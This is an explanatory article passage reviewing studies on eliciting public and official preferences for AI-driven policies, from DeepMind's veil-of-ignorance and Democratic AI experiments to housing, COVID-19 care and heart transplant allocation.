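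On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and Britons would accept 5. But the public servant took eight weeks in the American version and four in the British one, so in both countries people would accept about 2 extra points to shorten the wait by a tenth.

When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the average British answer was 45.4, slightly in favour of the human. People therefore cared about who decided as well as about the results. Asking them to choose only between AI systems would not have revealed this. In a third experiment, Dong and colleagues offered only pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as other people did, but the experiment could not show whether they wanted a program at all.

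Current claimants were also less willing than others to let the program decide, by about 6 points in both countries. Other people overestimated claimants' willingness, even in Britain, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants were only a fifth of the representative American sample, so an average over everyone would mostly reflect the views of people who are not subject to the system.

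Offering people "no system" as an option also requires a fair description of what would happen instead. In Amsterdam, that would have meant showing people the caseworkers' errors next to the model's. The Council might have given the same answer, since it already believed that the caseworkers discriminated.

Even with the extra option, respondents do not decide which options are offered, and nobody has to act on their choice. Amsterdam received a clear "no" in March 2022 but ran the pilot a year later. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city to stop, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Respondents choosing between Smart Check and the caseworkers could not have expressed that preference.

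## Choosing the rule an AI applies to a group

Amsterdam consulted its benefit recipients after officials had already decided what Smart Check was for. In two sets of experiments at the AI company Google DeepMind, participants instead chose the rule that an AI would apply to everyone in a small group. In one set, they picked a principle from behind a veil of ignorance. In the other, they experienced two rules and then voted for one.

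### Whose trees the assistant collects

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse. The researchers told participants that a larger harvest would earn a larger bonus. The other three players were computer programs, but in four of the studies participants believed they were people.

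An AI assistant could collect extra trees for the group, and the participant chose one of two principles for it:

- the maximising principle, "Collect as many trees as possible", which sent the assistant to the dense fields;
- the prioritising principle, which told it to collect trees "for the players who are most disadvantaged".

Half of the participants chose before they knew which field they would get, and the others chose afterwards.

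Suppose the fields yield 4, 6, 14 and 16 trees without help, and the assistant can add either 8 trees to each dense field or 5 to each sparse one. Maximising gives 4, 6, 22 and 24 trees, an average of 14. Prioritising gives 9, 11, 14 and 16, an average of 12.5. Someone behind the veil who cares only about their own average harvest should choose maximising. But if utility is the logarithm of the harvest, being assigned a random field is as good as a guaranteed 12.2 trees under prioritising and only 10.6 under maximising. Choosing the prioritising principle is therefore compatible with both Harsanyi's rule and Rawls's.

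*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) includes a chart showing that almost 75% of people behind the veil chose the prioritising principle over the maximising one. Well under half of those who knew which field was theirs chose to prioritise. The table shows how the effect of the veil varied across the five studies.

| Study | People analysed | Odds ratio for choosing to prioritise | 95% confidence interval |
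|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2. Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3. Live video game | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4. Participants knew the others were programs | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | Not significant (p = 0.21) | – |

If 75% of people choose an option, the odds are 3 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.6, the odds in the comparison group are 3 divided by 2.6, or about 1.15 to 1, which means 54% choose it. The ratio of 9.3 comes from a small study, and the two large studies suggest a smaller effect.

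The fifth study poses a problem for outcome-level elicitation because participants saw the whole outcome distribution, in bar charts of everyone's harvest under each principle, and lacked only the verbal descriptions. Weidinger and colleagues think that people need such descriptions to start reasoning morally. The word "disadvantaged" may also have hinted at who deserved help. With 196 participants, though, the study could have missed a real effect.

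### Fairness or insurance

After the game, participants explained their choice in their own words and answered questions about their politics and attitude to risk. Raters who did not know each participant's group marked the explanations that mentioned fairness or equality. Weidinger and colleagues then measured how well each factor predicted choices made behind the veil, on a scale of fit from 0 to 100%. In the first study, mentions of fairness scored 51.2%, risk attitude 6.5%, and two measures of political orientation 2.5% and 1.0%. The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

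The comparison favours fairness, however, because participants explained their specific choice after making it, whereas the risk questions asked about general attitudes. Someone who has just told an AI to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field they would get, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". That could express concern for other people or a wish for insurance.

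The fourth study suggests that participants were insuring themselves. The veil made them more likely to prioritise the sparse fields even though they knew that nobody else could gain or lose. The students in Schildberg-Hörisch's study likewise transferred money between two positions when nobody else was involved. Mentions of fairness still predicted choices better than risk attitude did (29.8% against 8.9%), so people evidently talk about fairness even when there is nobody to treat unfairly. They did so more often when they believed the other players were human, which suggests that concern for others played some part.

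### Once people knew their field

After the round, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The revealing cases are people whose principle had helped them in the old field but would not help them in the new one. The table gives the share of these people in the second study who kept their principle.

| | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
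|---|---|---|
| Had chosen to prioritise, now in a dense field | 66% | 30% |
| Had chosen to maximise, now in a sparse field | 29% | 33% |

Weidinger and colleagues see this as support for Rawls's idea that people will stand by principles they chose impartially. Self-interest is a simpler explanation for part of the gap between 66% and 30%. People who knew they had a sparse field could choose the prioritising principle because it helped them, and had no reason to keep it in a dense field.

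This probably does not explain the whole gap. If three-quarters of the people behind the veil chose to prioritise and 66% of those kept the principle, then about half of everyone behind the veil chose it and kept it. Among people who knew they had a sparse field, that share was at most 30%.

The second choice was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by staying loyal to a principle. The fourth and fifth studies found no significant difference in loyalty. In the third study, the researchers had to exclude 421 of the 707 participants from this test because participants' skill at the video game had put the harvests in a different order than expected.

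### Living under two referees

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues let people experience rules before judging them. Four players received coins in every round. One player got 10, and the other three all got the same number, which was 10 or fewer. Each player put some coins into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among the players.

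The AI's rule competed against three others:

- the strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally;
- the libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in;
- the liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins that they put in.

Suppose the players have 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The richest puts in 5 and the others put in everything, so the fund holds 17 coins and grows to 27.2.

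| Rule | Paid to the richest player | Richest player's total, with the 5 coins kept | Paid to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player would have done better by keeping all 10 coins. If that player does so in the next round, the others will get 6.4 coins each instead of 7.8. Under the strict egalitarian rule, everyone has an incentive to hold back, because players get back only 0.4 of each coin they put in the fund.

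The 756 people in a first experiment responded to these incentives. The richest players' contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon contributed more, but the richest did not. These reactions determine how much there is to share, but someone judging the fairness of a single payout would miss them.

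In the main experiments, groups played ten practice rounds with equal division and then ten rounds under each of two referees, known to them only as A and B. They then voted for a referee and played four more paid rounds. Each referee's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

### Training a rule to win votes

Researchers could not ask people to vote on every possible rule, so they built a simulated electorate.

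1. They recorded people playing under various rules, which gave them 4,809 games of ten rounds.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network saw what everyone had contributed and received, and predicted one player's next contribution.
3. They predicted votes with a formula. For each player, they divided every payout by the player's starting coins for the round and added up the results over the game. If R is this total, then

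   probability of voting for rule A over rule B = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(R_A − R_B)))

4. They trained another network to divide the fund, using only the players' starting coins and contributions in the current round. Over 10,000 updates, they adjusted it to win as many predicted votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the winner of an earlier simulated tournament.
5. They tested the resulting rule on new people, added those games to the data, and repeated the process.

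The formula in step 3 has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model that developers use to train language models, but it compares a player's results from two whole games instead of the scores of two answers. If rule A pays a player with 4 coins an extra 4 coins over the game, the formula gives an 80% chance that they vote for rule A. A player with 10 coins would need an extra 10 for the same chance.

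The formula uses only the voter's own payouts. According to the supplement to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, statistical models fitted real votes less well when they included inequality or other players' payouts. The AI's objective was therefore a sum of separate scores, one for each player. A dislike of inequality could influence the rule only through its effect on how much people contributed.

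The rule that emerged resembled the liberal egalitarian one, with a penalty for free riders. It paid people broadly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, which kept the rule simple enough to describe in words.

### How people voted

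The table shows the share of real players who voted for the AI's rule. The last column refers to a second AI rule, which the researchers trained on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings.

| Starting coins | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rule trained on selfish players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
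| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| All | 66% | 61% | 54% | 57% |

The AI's rule won all four contests overall, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small. Koster and colleagues report that it won 54.5% of the votes, although the counts in the preprint's supplement add up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8%. Much of that lead came from games in which everyone started with the same number of coins.

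In the most unequal games, 56% preferred the liberal egalitarian rule to the AI's. Koster and colleagues combined these games with the next most unequal ones and found no reliable difference, but their one-sided test could only detect a preference for the AI's rule. If the votes in the most unequal games were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about one time in 80. Members of a group share the same experience, so their votes may not be independent, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Still, a simple rule that philosophers had already proposed did at least as well as the AI's where inequality was greatest.

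The rule trained on selfish players paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richest soon stopped contributing. That left less to share, so even the poorer players lost out. When all four players started with the same number of coins, the two AI rules behaved almost identically, so the data on real behaviour mattered mostly when players started with unequal amounts.

Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games where the four players started with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, 62.4% of players preferred the AI's rule to the referees' choices. The referees responded less to contributions than the AI did, and gave too little to poorer players who had put in most of what they had. They had practised on only a few simulated games, while the AI had trained on millions, but Koster and colleagues point out that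 people also bring a lifetime of experience with sharing.

### An impartial choice and a self-interested vote

The two methods measure different things. Weidinger and colleagues asked people to choose without knowing what would benefit them, while Koster and colleagues' voters each kept the same starting coins throughout and knew how each rule had treated them. After voting, the players said which referee was fairer, which was better for the majority, and which was better for them. Their answers about their own benefit predicted their votes far better than any other answers did. Koster and colleagues describe the votes as "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested", since answers about fairness and cooperation also predicted them.

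A majority can therefore vote for a rule without thinking it gives the best distribution. In the example with 27.2 coins, a selfish group would vote three to one for the liberal egalitarian rule over the libertarian one, and a group with three rich players and one poor player might do the opposite. The result would depend on how many people were in each position, even if everyone had the same values.

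People who vote on a rule after experiencing it don't have to understand a formula or imagine its effects, as they would in a survey, and they can see how others react to it. Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes choose differently when they learn about options from experience instead of a description. But ten rounds are a small sample. A rule may look good because the other three players happened to be generous, and each voter sees its effect on only one group. The method also requires that people can try both rules without harm, which isn't possible for most medical and welfare policies.

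An experiment could combine the two approaches by letting people live under both rules and redrawing everyone's starting coins after the vote. Voters would know from experience what each rule does but not which position they would hold next. They would still have a personal stake, though, and Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) conclude in their literature survey, *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, that people's preferences behind a veil differ from their preferences as a social planner.

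### Majorities, menus and small games

An AI that maximises votes may sacrifice a minority. Suppose a new rule raises three players' payouts by one round's worth of starting coins each and cuts the fourth player's by three rounds' worth. The formula predicts about 0.8 votes from each winner and almost none from the loser, for a total of about 2.4 out of 4. Increasing the fourth player's loss would barely lower that total, because nobody can cast fewer than zero votes.

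Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that the minority in their game was the richest player, just as the rich are a minority in most real societies, and that designers could add protections for minorities to the objective, similar to those in law. Neglecting the minority did backfire for the rule trained on selfish players, but only because the richest player could withdraw money that the others needed. A poor minority with little to contribute would not have that leverage.

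Both experiments also restricted people to a choice between two options. This matters especially for Weidinger and colleagues' experiment, because most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had preferred to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. A participant who wanted the AI to bring every field up to a minimum and then collect as many trees as possible could not choose that, and might have picked prioritising the worst-off as the closest option. Weidinger and colleagues agree that researchers should test such mixed principles, along with equal benefits or equal time for everyone. Koster and colleagues' training searched a much larger range of rules, but people still voted on only two at a time.

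In both games, luck alone determined who started at a disadvantage. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people care a lot about where income differences come from, and that a majority will not necessarily support policies that favour the worse-off. An assistant in a real workplace would deal with people who are behind for many reasons, including lack of effort. Weidinger and her co-author Iason Gabriel told Nautilus, in *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), that their study was a proof of concept and that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate procedures. Koster and colleagues similarly reject "AI government" and see their method as a way to develop proposals that elected representatives could adopt or refuse.

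They also leave open whether people would accept a referee they knew was an AI. The voters did not know which referee was human. Dong and colleagues' British participants slightly preferred a public servant to an equally fast and accurate program.

### Later experiments

Simulated voters create a circular problem, which Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deep mechanism design*. Finding a good rule requires an accurate model of how people would behave under it, but researchers can only observe that behaviour once they have the rule. *HCMD-zero* (2022) addresses this by starting with a random rule and alternating between human games and training. At least in this game, the procedure reached a rule similar to the earlier one after seven rounds of improvement. It used 1,242 games instead of 4,809 and did not need the liberal egalitarian rule as an opponent.

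Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know that their behaviour will be used to train a rule might act strategically to influence it. They also point out that counting votes leaves out deliberation, in which people hear each other's reasons and may change their minds. They think the field is still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

Voting in the DeepMind game was also free. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of five voted in each of 25 rounds on how to redistribute a common fund. Each person received 10 units per round, and voting cost 0, 1 or 3 units, depending on the group. If a charge keeps some people from voting, the chosen rule reflects only the preferences of those who pay.

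*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) replaces human participants with AI agents. It reruns an income experiment behind a veil of ignorance with 33 groups of agents and compares them with 34 human groups. The agents rank four principles of justice and must all agree on one. Their answers could show whether language models reproduce human judgments, but they cannot replace the tests in other countries that Weidinger and colleagues asked for.

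Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, kept Democratic AI's simulated players but dropped its votes. In their game, an AI allocates resources to people, who can either give back more than they received or keep the proceeds. The researchers trained the AI to maximise the players' total return, an additive objective that ignores who gets what. They therefore chose the objective themselves, which Democratic AI was meant to avoid.

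## Choosing housing and COVID-19 care policies by their results

A city can estimate from past records what different policies for housing homeless people would achieve, then ask officials to compare the estimates. It can't try out the policies first, as players in the DeepMind games could try out a rule before voting on it. In 2020 Phebe Vayanos of the University of Southern California and others developed robust active preference elicitation, a method for choosing which comparisons to ask for. They designed it with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority in mind.

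At the time, the authority scored each homeless person's vulnerability from 0 to 17 using a questionnaire. Its guidelines recommended permanent supportive housing, which combines affordable housing with health care and other services, for people who scored 12 or more. People who scored 7 or less were to get short-term help with rent, and those in between could get either. Nobody had designed these thresholds to achieve a particular result, such as keeping as many people housed as possible.

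### From records to candidate policies

The housing study was a numerical exercise that used historical records, and no officials answered questions for it. The records covered 22,165 single adults whom homeless services in 16 regions assessed between 2015 and 2018. Each policy was a small decision tree, in which a few yes-or-no tests determined a person's chances of getting permanent housing, short-term help or other services only.

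1. They estimated how many people would still have housing a year later under any given policy. The records show only what happened after the help each person actually received. The researchers therefore predicted the results of the alternatives, and corrected the predictions using people who had received the help that the policy would have given them.
2. They described each policy by 17 attributes. One was the share of people still housed and two measured how simple the tree was. The other 14 concerned fairness, and included the share still housed in each racial, age and gender group and the lowest share in each of these three classifications.
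3. They drew random weights for the attributes and searched for the tree that scored best with those weights without using more housing than was available. Repeating this produced 25 candidates.

The method assumes that an official's utility is linear, with a fixed weight for each of the 17 attributes. It can still represent an official's preference for balance between groups, because one of the attributes is the result for the worst-off group.

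### Two attributes and two questions

Suppose an official must choose one of four policies by two attributes, the share of all people still housed and the share of the worst-off racial group still housed. Each attribute is rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 100. The official gives the first attribute a weight of *w* and the second 1 − *w*.

| Policy | Everyone | Worst-off group | Utility |
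|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100w |
| B | 80 | 50 | 50 + 30w |
| C | 50 | 80 | 80 − 30w |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 − 100w |

Before the first question, *w* could be anything from 0 to 1. The regret of a recommendation is the utility of the official's best policy minus the utility of the recommended one. If we recommended B and *w* turned out to be 0, the official would get 50 instead of the 100 that D offers, so the regret would be 50. No other policy has a smaller worst-case regret than B.

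Each answer rules out some weights. An official who prefers B to C must have 50 + 30w ≥ 80 − 30w, so *w* is at least 0.5. To choose a question, the method considers every pair of policies and every possible answer, finds the safest recommendation after each answer, and assumes that the official will give the least helpful one:

best question = the one that minimises [max over answers] [min over recommendations] [max over remaining weights] of the regret

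| First question | Weight at which the two policies tie | Worst-case regret after the less helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.71 | 20 |
| A or C | 0.62 | 20 |
| A or D | 0.50 | 15 |
| B or C | 0.50 | 15 |
| B or D | 0.38 | 20 |
| C or D | 0.29 | 20 |

Suppose the official first compares B and C and prefers B. The safest recommendation is then A, with a regret of at most 15. The best second question is whether the official prefers A or B. If the official chooses A, *w* is above 0.71 and A is the best policy. If the official chooses B, *w* is between 0.5 and 0.71, and B is the best policy throughout that range. Two answers therefore reduce the regret to zero without revealing the exact weight.

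With 17 attributes, the possible weights form a many-sided region, and each answer cuts off part of it. Planning a whole series of questions would take too much computation, so the method chooses each question as if it were the last.

Another version of the method maximises worst-case utility instead of minimising regret. After the official says they prefer B to C, policy A might be worth as little as 50, but B is worth at least 65, so this version recommends B where the regret version recommends A. It can be so cautious that asking questions is useless. If the official could also choose a coin toss between B and C, that option would be worth 65 on average whatever *w* was. Asking a question could not guarantee more, because *w* might be exactly 0.5, where none of the four policies is worth more than 65.

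### Allowing for inconsistent answers

People sometimes pick the option they value slightly less. The method therefore allows a small error in utility for each answer and limits the total error across all answers. This limit rises with the square root of the number of questions.

Suppose the limit in the example is 6 points and the official has preferred B to both C and A. The weight could then be from 0.4 to 0.8 instead of from 0.5 to 0.71. B remains the safest recommendation, but its worst-case regret rises from 0 to 6.

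As in the search over cancer classifiers, this allowance covers close calls but not careless clicks, which can rule out the official's true weight.

The researchers tested the method on the 25 housing policies by simulating officials' answers from 50 random sets of weights. After seven questions, the regret version always recommended the simulated official's favourite policy if the answers were consistent, and one of the official's top six if they were not. These are good results for so few questions, since 25 policies form 300 pairs. But the researchers gave the simulated officials linear utilities, so the test could not show whether real officials have them. The method also chooses only from the listed policies, whereas Zilberstein and colleagues use the weights they elicit to optimise a new policy.

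### The COVID-19 experiment

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the worst-case-utility version on real respondents. They recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 193. About half of these worked in health care, and most were young and white. Participants imagined they were hospital professionals in May 2020, helping to set guidelines for who should get a critical care bed when there were too few.

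The researchers generated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and days spent waiting, and simulated each on British data from April to July 2020. The web page showed two policies at a time and described each with 14 figures: the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the survival rate and chance of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The algorithm also used two measures of inequality between age groups, which participants did not see because the researchers considered them harder to interpret.

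Each participant made 21 comparisons.

1. The method chose ten questions, adapting each to the earlier answers.
2. A random draw chose another ten. Half of the participants answered these first, and everyone solved three short puzzles between the two sets to clear their memory.
3. The computer made a recommendation from each set of ten answers, using the same worst-case rule for both.
4. Participants compared the two recommended policies without being told which was which.

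| Final answer | People | Share of all 193 | Share of the 155 with a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the policy from the chosen questions | 94 | 49% | 61% |
| Preferred the policy from the random questions | 61 | 32% | 39% |
| No preference | 38 | 20% | – |

Johnston and colleagues report that the method outperformed random questions by 21%, which is the difference between 94 and 61 people, divided by 155. It doesn't mean that people valued the recommended policies 21% more or that 21% more people were satisfied. If the participants had picked at random, a margin this large would have occurred about one time in 100, so the chosen questions probably helped. The experiment does not show whether either policy was a participant's favourite among the 25, or whether questions about whole policies work better than questions about individual patients.

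Participants may not have studied the figures closely. They took 6.5 minutes on average to complete the questionnaire, which leaves less than 19 seconds for each comparison of 28 figures, even if the puzzles took no time. Careless answers would tend to push the final result towards an even split, so the method might do better with attentive people. But carelessness would also weaken the evidence that preferences varied. Johnston and colleagues point out that 128 of the 193 people gave a unique series of answers to the chosen questions, but about 160 would have done so if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

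Another difficulty is that the method may misinterpret the answers of people who are torn between two policies. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish people who are torn between two strong priorities from people who are indifferent because neither option matters to them. Someone torn between saving the most life-years and treating age groups equally might press the "no preference" button or pick a policy arbitrarily. The method would treat pressing the button as a sign that the policies are almost equally good, and an arbitrary pick as a real preference. Participants used the button for only 9% of questions, and more than half never used it. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed.

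### Equal housing or equal results

No published study has tested the method with the Los Angeles officials for whom Vayanos's team designed it. However, in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) showed simulated policies to 13 policymakers who influence how the city allocates housing. They included representatives of service providers and advisers to the authority, and two had been homeless.

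The policymakers already knew that equal access had not produced equal results. A committee of the authority had found that Black people were at least as likely as other groups to receive permanent supportive housing, but much more likely to return to homelessness. The interviewer showed a chart of the historical allocation and two simulated alternatives. One gave permanent housing to the same share of each racial group, and the other equalized the share of each group that left homelessness. Either would have helped about 300 more people leave homelessness than the historical policy did.

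A policy can rarely achieve both kinds of equality. Suppose two groups of 100 people share 20 homes, and everyone who gets a home leaves homelessness. Without a home, 60% of the first group and 50% of the second would leave anyway. If each group gets ten homes, 64 people in the first group and 55 in the second leave homelessness. The second group would have to get all 20 homes for the results to be equal, at 60 people in each group.

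The policymakers generally welcomed the gains in fairness but disagreed about which kind of equality to aim for. One worried that the equal-results policy relied on records of a system that might have neglected Latino and Asian people, and "felt better" about equal allocation. Another objected to equal allocation because "not every person needs permanent supportive housing". These objections are about the data and people's needs as much as the value of equality. A pairwise choice would have recorded which policy each person preferred, but not that better data might change that preference.

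The interviews also cast doubt on the estimates. Estimating the results of untried policies requires records of everything that influenced both who got housing and how they fared. The 2020 housing study assumed this was mostly true of its records. But policymakers described the data as "messy" and "inaccurate a lot of times", and said caseworkers often know things about a client that the records omit. One policymaker recalled having to house particular people because a politician had called. The simulated results that officials compare may therefore differ from what the policies would produce.

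Most of the policymakers also wanted staff to be able to overrule the computer, but the simulated results assume that staff always follow it. All but one saw some benefit in using AI to match people with housing. They may have been this open partly because the interviewer was an AI researcher and two of her co-authors had helped develop the policies on the chart.

### Side effects of a priority rule

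Even with perfect estimates, officials can only weigh the disparities that someone has measured. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show how prioritizing people by one characteristic can create a disparity in another. Using counts of people in Toronto's shelters in October 2024, they considered a hypothetical rule that housed families before single adults. Refugees were more likely than other shelter residents to be in families, so they benefited even though the rule did not use refugee status. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get a place. Moon and Guha put the refugees' advantage at 26%.

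The size of the disparity depends on how one measures it. Suppose a city's shelters house 500 refugees, 150 of them in families, and 500 other people, 100 of them in families. Families have priority, and everyone with the same priority has an equal chance.

| Places available | Refugees housed | Others housed | Gap in percentage points | Refugees' chance relative to others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
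| 50 | 6% | 4% | 2 | 1.5 times |
| 250 | 30% | 20% | 10 | 1.5 times |
| 625 | 65% | 60% | 5 | 1.08 times |

When housing is scarcest, the gap in percentage points is small but the ratio is at its highest. Moon and Guha argue that officials may look at the percentage-point gap and accept the rule, while people waiting for housing experience the ratio. They did not ask either group, but researchers could do so with outcome-level elicitation. The choice of measure would also affect the objective, because a linear utility with a fixed weight on the percentage-point gap penalizes the first row only a fifth as much as the second.

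A weaker rule reduces the side effect. If the Toronto rule reserved 70% of the housing for families and 30% for single adults, the refugees' advantage would fall from 26% to 13%. But fewer families would get housing, so officials would have to decide how much of the original priority to give up.

They could make that decision only if each policy's description included refugees' results. In the COVID-19 experiment, the researchers described results by age alone because they lacked data on outcomes by both age and race. If patients' ages differed between racial groups, a policy that favoured some ages could also have favoured some races, and the participants who chose it would not have known.

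## Choosing heart transplant policies by their results

Zilberstein and colleagues used people's answers to build a new policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States, whereas the housing study was limited to 25 ready-made policies. They asked which results people wanted from the whole system, then used a computer to work out which patients should get which hearts.

### Questions about patients and questions about results

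Researchers who study organ allocation usually ask people about patients. For kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, they have asked which of two patients should get priority. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation rules, ran a related exercise for lungs. It asked participants which attribute in each pair, such as blood type and distance, should matter more in ranking candidates, all else being equal. The analytic hierarchy process, a standard technique, turns such answers into percentage weights.

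OPTN's lung committee compared the answers with the weights implied by the existing policy (OPTN, 2020). The old lung score gave two-thirds of its weight to medical urgency and one-third to survival after transplant, and participants seemed to want a different balance. The composite score that replaced it in 2023 gave the two equal weight. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the shares: 25% for survival on the waiting list, 25% for survival after transplant, 15% for patients who are biologically hard to match, 25% for children and past organ donors, and 10% for short distances and other efficiencies.

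Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends, because respondents have to predict what a priority rule will achieve. Suppose a type O heart arrives and two equally ill patients need it. Patient A has type O blood and can accept only type O hearts, while patient B has type AB and can accept any. If half of all hearts are type O and only one more will arrive in time, giving the first heart to A saves both patients, while giving it to B saves both only half the time. A respondent who wants to save as many people as possible should choose A, but may not know enough about blood types and supply to do so. If researchers ask about deaths instead, the respondent can say that fewer is better.

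OPTN's approach does consider results, however. Valapour and colleagues simulated several sets of lung weights and predicted that deaths on the waiting list would fall by 36% to 47%, with the largest falls where efficient placement had less weight. A committee can therefore ask people about weights and then check the results those weights are predicted to produce. But the participants in the weighting exercise never said how many deaths they would accept in exchange for shorter journeys.

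Some people also value giving certain patients priority for its own sake. A person may think that someone who once donated a kidney deserves priority for a lung, whatever that does to survival rates. The lung score gives 5% of its points for being a past donor. Researchers who ask only about results would miss this view unless they included a result such as the share of past donors who get a transplant.

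### Six results on one screen

Zilberstein and colleagues chose six results with help from clinical experts. The table shows a sample question from their survey. Participants could choose option A, option B or "too close to call". The second column gives the range of each result, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Result | Scale, from worst to best | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
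| Average life years gained per heart | 5 to 22 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year | 50% to 100% | 53.5% (2,324 deaths a year) | 67.4% (1,632 deaths) |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 77.1% (3,857 transplants) | 75.2% (3,762 transplants) |
| Transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 62.6% (626 transplants) | 57.2% (572 transplants) |
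| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged people | 20% to 80% | 26.0% (651 transplants) | 26.8% (669 transplants) |
| Average miles a heart travels | 1,000 to 0 | 854 | 805 |

"Biologically disadvantaged" means that a patient has type O blood or has antibodies against the tissue of more than half of potential donors.

Option B is better on four results, but under it fewer people get a transplant within a year, and the rate for disadvantaged communities is lower. Zilberstein and colleagues assume a linear utility, with six fixed weights that add up to 1. Option B's lead in waiting-list survival covers 28% of the scale for that result, and option A's lead for disadvantaged communities covers 9% of its scale. Someone who cared only about these two results would choose A if they gave the rate for disadvantaged communities more than three times the weight of waiting-list survival.

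The counts on the screen cannot all be right. They imply about 5,000 patients a year, of whom 3,857 get a transplant under option A. That leaves fewer than 1,150 who could die without one, yet the screen shows 2,324 such deaths. The interface apparently applied the death rate to all 5,000 patients, although the rate covers only those who don't get a transplant. Applying it only to them gives about 530 deaths under A and 400 under B. The difference is then about 130 deaths instead of the 692 shown, so participants who relied on the counts may have given waiting-list survival too much weight.

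### Finding the weights

The computer searches for each participant's weights in two phases. The first uses cutting planes. The computer finds the centre of the set of weights that are still possible, then constructs two options that would score equally under those central weights but differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. As in the housing study, each answer cuts off part of the set. This phase lasts for at most 30 questions. It usually makes fast progress, but it can stall, and nobody can predict how many questions it will need.

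In the second phase, called sieving, the researchers show only options whose six rescaled results have squares that add up to 1. Among these options, a person's favourite always has results in the same proportions as the person's weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights. For example, suppose a person gives two results weights of 3 and 4. An option with results of 0.6 and 0.8 scores (3 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.8) = 5, while one with 0.8 and 0.6 scores 4.8 and one with 0 and 1 scores 4.

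1. The computer covers the space of options with millions of points and deletes those that the first phase has ruled out.
2. It draws a random sample of the remaining points, and the participant's comparisons sort the sample from best to worst.
3. The order implies that many points outside the sample cannot be the favourite either. The computer deletes them, which on average removes at least half of the points.
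4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until few points remain, and then finds the best of them through direct comparisons.

With *d* results and a permitted error of ε in the weights, any method needs a number of questions at least proportional to d log(1/ε). The two-phase method needs at most 30 questions plus, on average, a number proportional to d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)). This upper bound is much higher than the minimum, but the method needed fewer questions than the bound in simulations with six results. Sieving alone took more than 100 questions at high precision, cutting planes alone took up to about 50, and the two-phase method, which combines them, took fewer than either. A method by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik was about as fast, but the two-phase method had 30% less error when the simulated respondents made mistakes.

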